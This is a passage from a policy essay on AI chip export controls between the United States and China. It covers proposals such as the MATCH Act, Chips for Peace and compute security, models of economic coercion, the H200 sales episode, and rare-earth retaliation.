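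Brown ranks the chips that Chinese companies use by how much power the United States keeps over them. It has the most power over chips they rent remotely, because the American government or the data centre's owner can cut off access at any moment. Rented chips are easier to control in the United States than in Malaysia, for example. The United States has less power over exported chips, because it can refuse future shipments but has little control over chips already delivered. It has very little power over chips that China makes with its own supply chain. Washington could bargain with access to a million rented Nvidia chips in Johor, but not with a million Huawei chips in Shenzhen, even if they did the same work.

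The amounts are uncertain, but Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk estimated in October 2026 that the United States had more than 30 million H100-equivalents and China had about one million of its own design, with almost another million available to Chinese users through data centres in South-East Asia. If that is right, Chinese firms rent nearly as much computing power abroad as they get from Chinese chips at home.

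The ranking supports CSET's older advice to ban tools and sell chips, but it fits less well with what Washington is doing now. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, includes provisions to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres, and that a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 took a first step in that direction. Ending these rentals would immediately reduce China's compute, which is what supporters of denial want, but it would also use up the strongest form of leverage on Brown's list. Anyone who hopes to trade access for safety rules has more reason to let the rentals continue and threaten to end them.

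### The MATCH Act

Congress has taken up much of the denial programme in the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. It would also presume denial for all plants and affiliates of five companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC), so they could not avoid the rule by setting up a subsidiary under a new name. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that sponsors hope the second restriction will stop the five from buying equipment for older factories and moving it to advanced ones.

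American toolmakers such as Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Ball told Congress that sales to China by such foreign competitors jumped after the American controls began, so American firms lost the business and China still got similar equipment. The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would apply the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology or components.

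The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve its inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports that earlier drafts would have barred ASML's staff from maintaining restricted machines in China, but a late concession lets them do so with American permission. How much this weakens the bill will depend on how often Washington grants that permission.

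Congress is considering two related bills alongside it. For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location or inventory tracking for advanced chips sent abroad.

The MATCH Act would also make existing tool controls much harder to undo. A president can now tighten or loosen most of them by regulation, but ChinaTalk points out that no administration could reverse them on its own after enactment. Supporters of denial like this because they have watched the Trump administration reconsider chip restrictions several times. But a president who wanted to offer China tools in return for inspections would first have to persuade Congress to change the law.

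### Access in exchange for safety rules

The best-known plan for trading access predates the MATCH Act and has a different purpose. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) draws on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States offered to promote civilian nuclear energy while limiting its dangers. O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, wants the United States and other democracies to use their control over chips similarly. Member countries would make three commitments.

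They would regulate frontier AI at home, to common standards aimed only at catastrophic risks. A government might require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, and it would find those developers by monitoring the companies that operate the most compute. Members would also share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer countries, for example by offering subsidised use of models, computing capacity or cash. They would coordinate to keep dangerous systems from non-members by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing and by improving security for trained models.

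O'Keefe intends the commitments to support one another. Benefit-sharing gives a country a reason to accept regulation, and the export controls stop a country outside the agreement from attracting developers with laxer rules. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. He also warns that a country could take its share of chips or models and then leave. Brown's ranking suggests that members could reduce this risk by giving a country access to compute in data centres that other members control.

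This plan would leave regulation to individual states rather than a world AI regulator. A central body would set standards, much as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering, and each state would write them into its own law. International inspectors and other members would check the results. O'Keefe admits that nobody knows whether these checks can work at an acceptable cost. He also thinks the plan suits a world where private companies build frontier AI, because governments may be much less willing to regulate their own projects.

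Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a more formal version of the exchange. The third article of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with international safeguards. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, published online in 2025, would apply the same rule to state-of-the-art AI chips. A new International AI Agency would set safeguards and check compliance, and countries that failed could not import large quantities of the chips. Members could reassess a country that later came into compliance.

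Belfield would build the agreement in four steps. Members would first give every advanced chip an identity number and record its transfers. They could begin with reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Second, they would make whoever last held each chip responsible for it and audit the records at random. Third, they would have security features built into the chips. They would refuse chips to countries outside the system only in the fourth step. Governments would want the first three steps anyway to enforce existing export controls, so they could decide on a wider agreement later.

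Belfield argues that the penalty would remain effective because chips are hard to stockpile. A country might hoard this year's chips, but its developers would fall behind once everyone else had the next generation. This works against a country trying to compete at the frontier, but it would do less to deter one content to use older chips for something dangerous.

Belfield expects the first version of the agency to exclude China, because of general hostility between the US and China and American fears of espionage. But he thinks his plan is less hostile to China than the present controls, which cut it off from advanced chips without setting conditions for regaining access. The Secure Chips Agreement would allow some loosening if China gave verifiable assurances. He concedes that any such system encourages smuggling and domestic production, but replies that export controls already do so and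 that a Chinese supply chain able to replace foreign ones is "years if not decades away". He also concedes that countries such as the United Arab Emirates might resent being told to regulate AI before they could buy more chips.

O'Keefe is more worried about that supply chain. He says that if China succeeded in building an independent chip industry, Chips for Peace "would be seriously weakened unless China was admitted". Expulsion would no longer deprive China of chips, and China could sell them to anyone else the members had refused. O'Keefe already expects competition from Chinese technology aid that comes with fewer conditions.

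This concession implies a deadline for conditional access. Advocates of conditional access have to form the agreement, and preferably bring China into it, while foreign chips are still worth having. Like the denial camp, they therefore have an interest in tool controls, which might postpone the deadline. But they also need China to believe that good behaviour would get the controls lifted, and American negotiators will find that harder to promise if Congress fixes the controls in statute.

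### Chips as inputs to weapons

A third proposal targets terrorists and small hostile states more than China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* that advanced AI could help such groups make biological weapons or attack power grids. Governments have long tried to prevent such attacks by controlling the scarcest ingredients of weapons, such as enriched uranium or the precursors of nerve agents. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to control AI chips the same way, an approach they call "compute security".

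Each sale would first need a licence identifying the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Firms with good records could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. More enforcement officers would visit data centres to compare the chips with the records, and cameras that reveal tampering would monitor the chips between visits. Officials would also verify that obsolete or broken chips were destroyed, as they would under the MIRI treaty.

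Unlike uranium, chips can be programmed to help enforce limits on their use. A server at a known location can send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, and several servers can locate it to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a chip in the wrong country could then switch itself off. A chip might also need regular electronic permission to keep working, or connect only to approved chips so that smugglers could not assemble a large cluster. The researchers think software updates could add much of this to existing hardware, though they don't expect it to stop every smuggler.

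Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and perhaps infeasible. But Eastland reports that on 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install software that can report a processor's location for government audits.

Compute security would require less of China than the other plans would. After the Soviet collapse, the United States wanted Russia to guard its nuclear material, and helped pay for it, because a stolen warhead would have threatened both countries. Hendrycks and colleagues think China could likewise see a reason to track its own AI chips. That makes compute security the easiest proposal to share with a rival, but it also means the plan would not restrain either power's own frontier AI. For that, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on each power's ability to sabotage the other's projects.

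O'Keefe recognises that the comparison with uranium has limits. AI chips have many more harmless uses than uranium, and inspectors took decades to develop the methods they now use for nuclear material. A rule that treated every large chip order as a possible weapons programme would burden many hospitals, banks and universities to catch a few buyers.

### Whether allied law allows it

All these plans assume that the other countries in the supply chain can and will apply similar rules, but those countries have weaker legal powers than the United States. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Washington think tank CSIS, compared these powers in early 2025 and found the following.

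| Power | United States | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add chip tools to a national control list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Block named companies | Yes | Only by sanctions | Weapons and military cases | Limited | Limited |
| Apply advanced-chip controls to all of China | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Control foreign goods made with its technology | Yes | No | No | No | No |
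| Restrict help to Chinese chipmakers | Yes | No | No | Partly, by other laws | Partly, by other laws |

The top row matters most for tool controls. The Netherlands and Japan used existing laws in 2023 to require licences for chipmaking equipment, so they could presumably add more machines to their control lists. But such lists leave gaps. When Japan restricted sales of some chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to their Korean subsidiaries, which Japanese law did not reach.

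Most allied export controls grew out of international arrangements to stop the spread of weapons. The main one for civilian goods with military uses, the Wassenaar Arrangement, requires unanimity among its members, which include Russia, and commits them not to direct it against any particular country. The Secure Chips Agreement, by contrast, would require members to refuse chips to whole countries because of their AI rules, so most allies would need new laws as well as a new treaty. A tighter Dutch limit on DUV machines would need only a decision by the Dutch government.

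Delay has also given China time to buy more equipment. The United States announced its controls in October 2022, but Japan's did not take effect until July 2023, and the first Dutch controls on DUV machines followed in September 2023. CSIS cites customs data showing that Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from Japan and the Netherlands. The MATCH Act's negotiating period could give China another such opportunity, unless the Dutch and Japanese governments stopped approving sales during the talks.

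Washington can try to restrict allied exports without relying on allied law. Since December 2024 its foreign direct product rule has covered some foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American-origin chip. The rule counts a chip as American if American machines helped make it, which in practice includes almost every chip in the world. The same round of controls restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, with a possible exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent rules. Washington has some leverage to enforce the rule because it can cut off American components such as Cymer's light sources. But doing so would also delay the EUV machines that TSMC needs to make chips for Nvidia, which would harm the American AI industry.

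### Whether the allies are willing

The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November 2026 that his country "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could end ASML's business in China, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. Four days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Xinhua, a Chinese state outlet, covered the dispute prominently in *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), but other outlets reported the same objections. The French minister said the EU would respond if the law harmed European companies, as The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales* reports.

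Part of the reason is financial. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, and JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls would cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10% (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). Germany has an interest through Zeiss and Trumpf, and Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon face the same pressure in Japan. China has also threatened governments that follow US policy, and it denounced the plan to put the three bills into the defence package, Chow reported in July (2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

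Still, the Europeans mainly object to being forced. The Dutch have blocked EUV sales for seven years and require licences for DUV machines, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, offered closer coordination in the same statement that criticised the bill. The White House has told European officials that Congress is driving the legislation, which leaves some room for compromise. A negotiated agreement on further DUV limits seems possible, though perhaps with more exceptions than Brown and Khan would like.

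The quarrel is a bigger problem for conditional access than for denial. Allies could comply grudgingly with American tool controls and still slow China down. Chips for Peace requires them to accept common AI rules, share benefits and refuse customers for years, even when a refusal costs them money. O'Keefe suggested that allies might want formal procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members. Under the MATCH Act, Washington would set the terms and a deadline, which is close to what those procedures were meant to prevent.

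The Trump administration's Pax Silica initiative, which Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg announced in December 2025, offers allies access to American AI and software in return for access to their chipmaking, minerals and advanced manufacturing. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht thinks alliances based on this sort of exchange could be sturdier than those based on shared values, because each side would still need the other whoever won the next election. On that view, the Dutch have a reason to keep ASML indispensable and the United States has a reason to keep them satisfied.

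Leicht also recognizes reasons for allies to hesitate. Soon after the announcement, Washington was reported to have halted a technology agreement with Britain to win concessions on unrelated trade matters. The sums at stake will also grow, and a deal that officials can arrange quietly while AI is a small part of the economy will attract far more opposition once AI is a large part.

His most serious worry is that the United States wants to bring home the same industries it is asking its allies to contribute. If ASML helped America learn to build EUV machines, the Netherlands might be giving away the reason America needs a deal with it. TSMC's growing site in Arizona could raise the same concern in Taiwan. An ally that expects to lose its chokepoint within ten years has reason to sell as much as it can now, including to China.

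## The case that export controls defeat themselves

Critics of export controls think that China is planning for a time when the allied chokepoints no longer matter, and that each new restriction gives it more reason to hurry. If they are right, export controls use up leverage that governments might later need to enforce a compute limit.

### From one cut-off to a second supply chain

A Chinese chipmaker that buys its etching tools from an American firm normally has little reason to try a domestic tool that breaks down more often. Once the US government cuts off another Chinese company, the chipmaker has to assume it may be next. It starts testing a domestic tool as a backup, and the Chinese government helps to pay. The domestic toolmaker gains its first serious customer, which reports faults and buys the improved version. Meanwhile, the American firm loses orders and some of the revenue that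 funds its research. After enough rounds of testing and improvement, the domestic tool is adequate, and a further American ban does little damage.

A small model shows when a state would start down this road. Let p be the chance that a foreign government cuts off some good, L the loss if it does, and K the cost of building a substitute beforehand. The state builds when

$$p \times L > K$$

Suppose the loss from a cut-off (L) is 100 and the cost of building a replacement (K) is 20. If a state puts the chance of a cut-off (p) at 0.1, its expected loss is 10, so it waits. If p rises to 0.5, the expected loss is 50, so it builds. The threshold is p = 0.2, where the expected loss equals K. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a ban on one product can have wide effects by raising p for all the others.

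Controls can also raise K. If a ban on the machines needed to make the substitute raises K from 20 to 60, a state that expects a cut-off with probability 0.5 still waits, because 50 is less than 60. A ban on finished chips mainly raises p, while a ban on tools raises both p and K. This is a reason to take the self-defeat argument more seriously against chip controls than against tool controls. It also fits CSET's advice to withhold the tools and sell the chips.

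Once a state has spent 15 of the 20, it needs only 5 more to finish, and it will do so unless p falls below 0.05. Returning p to its original 0.1 would no longer be enough to stop it.

The political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno (2025) give Huawei as an example of this sort of adaptation in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. After the first Trump administration cut the company off from American chips, it built 5G base stations with older chips and wrote its own operating system. In 2023 it released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. It is also investing in a research centre for chipmaking equipment, including lithography machines. Many of the centre's 30,000 staff used to work for ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research.

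It is hard to know how much of China's push for domestic chips the controls caused. Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, several years before the Huawei ban, so Chinese planners may already have judged that the expected loss from being cut off exceeded the cost of building a domestic supply. The controls probably mattered more to Chinese companies, which had been content to buy the best foreign product and now had a commercial reason to want a domestic one.

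### A formal theory of coercion and fragmentation

The toy model treats p as given, but the country holding the chokepoint chooses how much to threaten, and its customers prepare with that in mind. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models both decisions.

The model has one dominant country, the hegemon, and many smaller ones. Every government first sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions on its own industries. The hegemon then threatens to withhold its goods unless foreign firms pay it, restrict their trade with others or make political concessions. A firm complies as long as complying costs less than losing access. The hegemon's power is therefore the gap between what the firm earns with the hegemon's goods and what it would earn without them.

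The simplest version concerns financial services, such as payment systems. Banks in each country combine the hegemon's service with a home-grown one to produce

$$f = \left(A_j x_j^{\sigma} + A_h x_h^{\sigma}\right)^{\beta/\sigma}$$

where $x_j$ and $x_h$ are the amounts used of the hegemon's service and the home service, β sets how quickly returns diminish, and σ sets how easily one service replaces the other. The important assumption is in the two productivity terms. $A_j$ rises as banks anywhere in the world use the hegemon's service more, whereas $A_h$ rises only with use at home. One shared system is thus more efficient than many national ones. It also makes every alternative worse, because few people use the alternatives, and this is what gives the hegemon its power.

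If other governments did nothing, the hegemon would push the world to rely on its service more than is efficient. But they foresee the threats, and in this version each government's best response is to subsidise the home service and restrict the foreign one until the country has decoupled completely. Each ignores the harm its exit does to the other users, and all of them end up worse off than with neither coercion nor defences against it. The hegemon loses too, and can do better by committing in advance to coerce less, for example through an international organisation, because other countries then stay in its network and it has more power than unlimited threats would give it.

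Clayton and colleagues also find that power grows disproportionately as the hegemon nears full control of an input. A standard formula for this type of production shows why. If a buyer spends a share s of its budget for some input on the hegemon's version, and other suppliers' prices stay the same, losing that version multiplies the input's effective cost by

$$(1-s)^{-1/(\varepsilon-1)}$$

where ε measures how readily the buyer can switch. With ε at 3, a buyer that depends on the hegemon for 95% of the input would see its cost rise about 4.5 times. At 85% the figure is 2.6. The same ten-point change from 55% to 45% makes hardly any difference (1.5 against 1.35). A country can therefore escape much of the pressure by developing a fairly small alternative, long before it is self-sufficient.

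That result is worrying for anyone who relies on a chip chokepoint, but it applies only partly to the chip supply chain because it assumes that a buyer can make up for an inferior input by using more of it. This is roughly true of AI chips, which companies can link together in larger numbers, but much less true of lithography, where a few mediocre domestic machines don't make up for the loss of ASML's.

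The theory also describes a hegemon that makes a demand and restores access to those who comply. Under a policy of denial, China cannot get EUV machines by complying with a demand, so it has nothing to gain by staying dependent on them. The theory fits conditional access better, and it supports the view that conditional access would last longer if its rules also constrained the United States. The result of complete decoupling comes from a deliberately simplified model and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

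### Lessons from the Cold War embargo

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from the closest historical precedent, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used CoCom from 1949 to 1994 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It was an informal body that met in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods.

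Cold War export controls tended to start narrow and then spread, because civilian technology strengthened the Soviet military, crises such as the invasion of Afghanistan led to demands for punishment, and American politicians attacked any sale that looked careless. In 1976 a Pentagon report urged officials to control manufacturing know-how as well as products, much as Washington later extended its chip controls to chipmaking tools. By the 1980s the Defense Department was insisting on controls for personal computers sold in ordinary shops. The present controls have grown faster. In October 2023 the United States extended licensing to 43 more countries, and in December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment. Each addition gives firms not yet covered more reason to expect that they will be.

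The Soviet Union also got much of the foreign technology it wanted. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to acquire it. The Pentagon calculated that their efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 within a decade. Some companies sold willingly. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied milling machines that the Soviets used to make quieter submarine propellers, and Toshiba agreed only after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

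The third lesson is that allies may resist controls that threaten their trade. When the United States applied its sanctions to European companies building a Soviet pipeline in the early 1980s, European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts. Trade with the Warsaw Pact then made up at most 10% of CoCom members' total trade. China today is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so the present coalition has more to lose.

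These lessons show that embargoes leak and cause quarrels, but not that they defeat themselves. The Soviet case is even evidence against the claim that embargoes lead their targets to develop substitutes. Forty years of denial gave the Soviet Union strong reason to build a competitive chip industry, but it never managed to. Factory managers had quotas to meet and no reward for trying new methods, and by the time engineers had copied a Western plant, the West had newer technology. A former head of the Pentagon's export control effort estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

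Lind and Mastanduno reply that China lacks this weakness. Its firms compete, sell abroad and absorb foreign technology well, and they now account for about 80% of the world's exports of solar cells and a similar share of lithium-ion batteries. This is a fair point about China's general abilities, but solar cells and batteries have no equivalent of an EUV machine, and Chinese firms built those industries with foreign equipment and expertise freely available. Neither precedent shows how quickly a capable economy can replace lithography tools while its rivals withhold them. Judging that requires measuring progress in Chinese fabs.

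### What supplier firms lose

Western companies base their case on the third step in the chain, lost revenue. CoCom offers some support, since American firms lost sales to European and Japanese competitors when Washington enforced the rules more strictly than its allies did. The clearest figure is the American share of the world satellite market, which fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005. American controls covered foreign satellites that contained American parts, so foreign manufacturers began designing those parts out. Lind and Mastanduno attribute the fall to the controls, though a market share can change for several reasons over seven years.

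Chip companies expect something similar. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero (CBS News, *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*, 2026). The chairman of SK Hynix has said of giving up China, "We won't be able to recover." Both men have an obvious interest in being allowed to sell, but the losses can still be real.

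For now, though, other customers are making up for lost Chinese sales. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that these could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that so many buyers were waiting for its newest chips that its revenue would not change. Similarly, ASML is expanding its capacity while China's share of its sales falls.

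This weakens the link between lost sales and lost innovation. A company that can sell everything it makes loses little by losing one customer, and it can keep paying for research. The link would matter more in one of the chip industry's recurring slumps, when Western suppliers would want Chinese orders that Chinese firms might already have taken. There is little evidence either way on innovation itself, because a drop in sales to China appears in a company's accounts, but there is no record of a machine that its engineers never had the budget to design.

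### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Many people who accept the self-defeat argument conclude that the United States should sell China chips good enough to discourage it from making its own. Huang has argued this for years. On a podcast in April 2026, he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

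Chip sales to China are supposed to take orders away from Huawei, leaving it with less revenue and experience to build on. They are also supposed to keep Chinese programmers writing for Nvidia's software, which makes switching harder later. The profits pay for American research, and Washington keeps the option of stopping supplies in a crisis. In the toy model, steady sales lower p, and they raise K by depriving the domestic substitute of customers.

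The seller has to choose a chip that is better than Huawei's, or nobody will want it, but not so much better that China gains computing power the controls were meant to withhold.

Supporters of sales also tend to overlook that an imported chip takes an order from Huawei only if Huawei could have filled it. Chinese demand for AI chips currently exceeds what Chinese fabs can make, so Huawei can presumably sell its whole output even if Nvidia is also selling there. If so, most imported chips add to China's compute and displace few domestic ones. The software argument is stronger, because programmers form habits even during a shortage.

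The policy also requires a willing buyer. In 2026 the United States found out whether it had one.

### The H200 episode

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, two behind its current Rubin chips, but it is still better than Chinese alternatives for training AI models. American rules had barred its export to China. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers.

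The Commerce Department published the terms on 15 January 2026. It replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar processors. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers;
- shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for use at home;
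- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening;
- an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips;
- the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, incurred a 25% tariff when they entered the United States on their way to China.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The US government later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

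Beijing then set its own limits. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told several companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prioritise Chinese processors for running finished models. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

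By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to cross the border, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 has the same peak rate of arithmetic as an H100 and more memory, so the chips in Hong Kong amounted to roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's October estimate put all of China's domestically designed AI chips at about a million H100-equivalents, so Beijing was holding up more than half as much computing power as its own industry had supplied.

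Chinese companies badly wanted the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the export rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price.

On 17 November, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but was "no longer shipping" them. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang had lost his job the week before, and the Commerce Department had announced its new restrictions the previous day. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports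 that those rules require data centres anywhere in the world to get an American licence before supplying large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China.

Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump intervened, but by early December it had not announced that it would restart H200 shipments. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has suggested China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Chinese state-backed media responded to Huang's return with new calls for self-reliance.

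Beijing's limits closely resemble the defence that Clayton and colleagues describe, in which a government restricts the foreign input and steers buyers to the home alternative. They are also a serious problem for the policy of selling chips to keep China dependent, since Beijing accepted little of what Washington offered. Chinese officials may instead have been holding out for better chips, or may have disliked having American laboratories inspect the hardware first. They did let in some H200s for training, where domestic chips are weakest, which suggests they were rationing imports to protect Huawei's market more than refusing them on principle.

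### Why easing the controls may not slow substitution

The main reply to the self-defeat argument is that it is too late to act on it. Once a government has cut a country off, that country has little reason to believe a promise not to do it again. In the toy model, if a promise lowers China's estimate of p only from 0.5 to 0.4, the expected loss is still 40, which exceeds the cost of 20, so China keeps building. Easing the controls would then give China more compute without making it any more dependent.

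Recent American policy gives Beijing good reason for doubt. In spring 2025 the Trump administration restricted chip-design software and Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules. By August it had allowed both again, reportedly in return for Chinese minerals. It opened the way for H200 sales to China that December, then tightened the rules on rented compute in November 2026. A Chinese company that had planned its data centres around the H200 would have lost its supplier within a year of Trump's December announcement.

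Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon gains from binding itself, but it is hard to see how Washington could do so here. A president's promise lasts only until policy changes, and Congress is trying to make controls harder to lift, which would commit the United States in the opposite direction. The most convincing assurance would be something Washington cannot take back, such as a large stockpile of chips or the machines to make them, but handing those over would give up the leverage that the sales were supposed to preserve.

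The reply is incomplete because Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia's chips, as their orders and black-market prices show. Beijing would have had little need for import limits if it expected companies to buy Chinese chips anyway. Easing export controls could therefore slow companies' switch to Chinese chips if the Chinese government let it, but for most of 2026 the government did not.

However, if China already expects to be cut off, the self-defeat argument is also much weaker against new controls on China. In the model, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the state start building, but at 0.8 it is already building, so raising p to 0.9 changes nothing. Real governments can always spend more, so further controls might still speed China up somewhat. But the argument was strongest before the first big cut-offs. *The Illusion of Controls*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2023, already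 warned that supply chains are hard to turn into weapons.

The argument is now stronger for countries that Washington has not yet cut off. The November rule put Singapore, Brazil and three other countries under chip licensing, and the MATCH Act would override the Dutch and Japanese governments if they refused to follow. These countries could buy Huawei's chips once China has enough to export, or redesign their machines to avoid American parts, as satellite makers once did, though none is likely to build a whole chip industry. An American-led compute limit depends on their cooperation, but each new restriction gives them more reason to prepare to do without American technology.

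## The argument from mutual vulnerability

China also has leverage, because it supplies goods that the United States and its allies cannot quickly replace. The most important are the rare earths, 17 metals used in strong magnets, lasers and protective coatings. China mined about 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and produced 91% of the refined metal, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Carmakers and weapons manufacturers are the most exposed, but chip factories need small amounts too. Mutual vulnerability means that each side can seriously harm the other by withholding goods like these.

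### Two conclusions from the same exposure

Some writers conclude that coercion no longer works, because the target can retaliate until both sides give up. In *Stubborn Interdependence*, Gardels points to July 2025, when Washington lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China and Beijing eased its controls on rare earths. "They had things we wanted, and we have things they wanted," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained. Gardels infers that neither government can now dictate terms without risking comparable countermeasures. Henry Farrell, who helped develop the theory of weaponised interdependence, sees a similar change. *The Weaponized World Economy*, which he co-wrote for Foreign Affairs, argues that the United States exploited chokepoints unilaterally for two decades and must now defend itself against countries that have their own.

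Others think the same exposure could lead both sides to keep a bargain. In *Managing Sino-American interdependence*, Xu (2026), an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, compares "mutually assured economic pain" to nuclear deterrence. He argues that neither government has to trust the other, so long as each knows that escalation would hurt its own firms and consumers. He concedes that trade did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, but attributes this to Europe's dependence being one-sided and concentrated in energy. Sun's self-published essay, *Viewing Sino–U.S. Offensive and Defensive Dynamics in Computing Power*, applies the idea to compute. Sun expects mutual constraint to prevent a crushing victory by either side for now, but fears that repeated retaliation will wreck the system they share, and therefore calls for technological arms control.

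Natalucci and Rebucci (2026), in *Chips & tokens at the fault lines*, derive predictions by contrasting mutual vulnerability, which they call "economic MAD" after the Cold War's mutually assured destruction, with a world in which only the United States has real leverage. In that world, Washington would escalate, China would give way or retaliate symbolically, and companies would worry only about American rules. Under economic MAD, both governments would escalate with comparable force and then suspend their measures without repealing them, and companies would worry about both. The two sides needn't be equally strong, because the weaker one only has to be able to do the other enough harm.

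### China's rare-earth controls of 2025

China had been preparing its controls since at least 2023, when it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in some kinds of chip. In December 2024, as Washington widened its chip controls, China banned sales of both metals to the United States.

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Shipments of magnets to the United States fell sharply, and Ford had to close its Chicago plant in May, according to Evli's *Mutually assured recession*. Meanwhile, American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125%.

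A first truce that month soon weakened. Kelly and Hirson describe in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* how Washington warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's AI chips could break American law, and Beijing responded by tightening its rare-earth licensing. The United States then cut off supplies of ethane and aircraft parts. Talks in London in June calmed the dispute, and Washington eased its restrictions on chip-design software.

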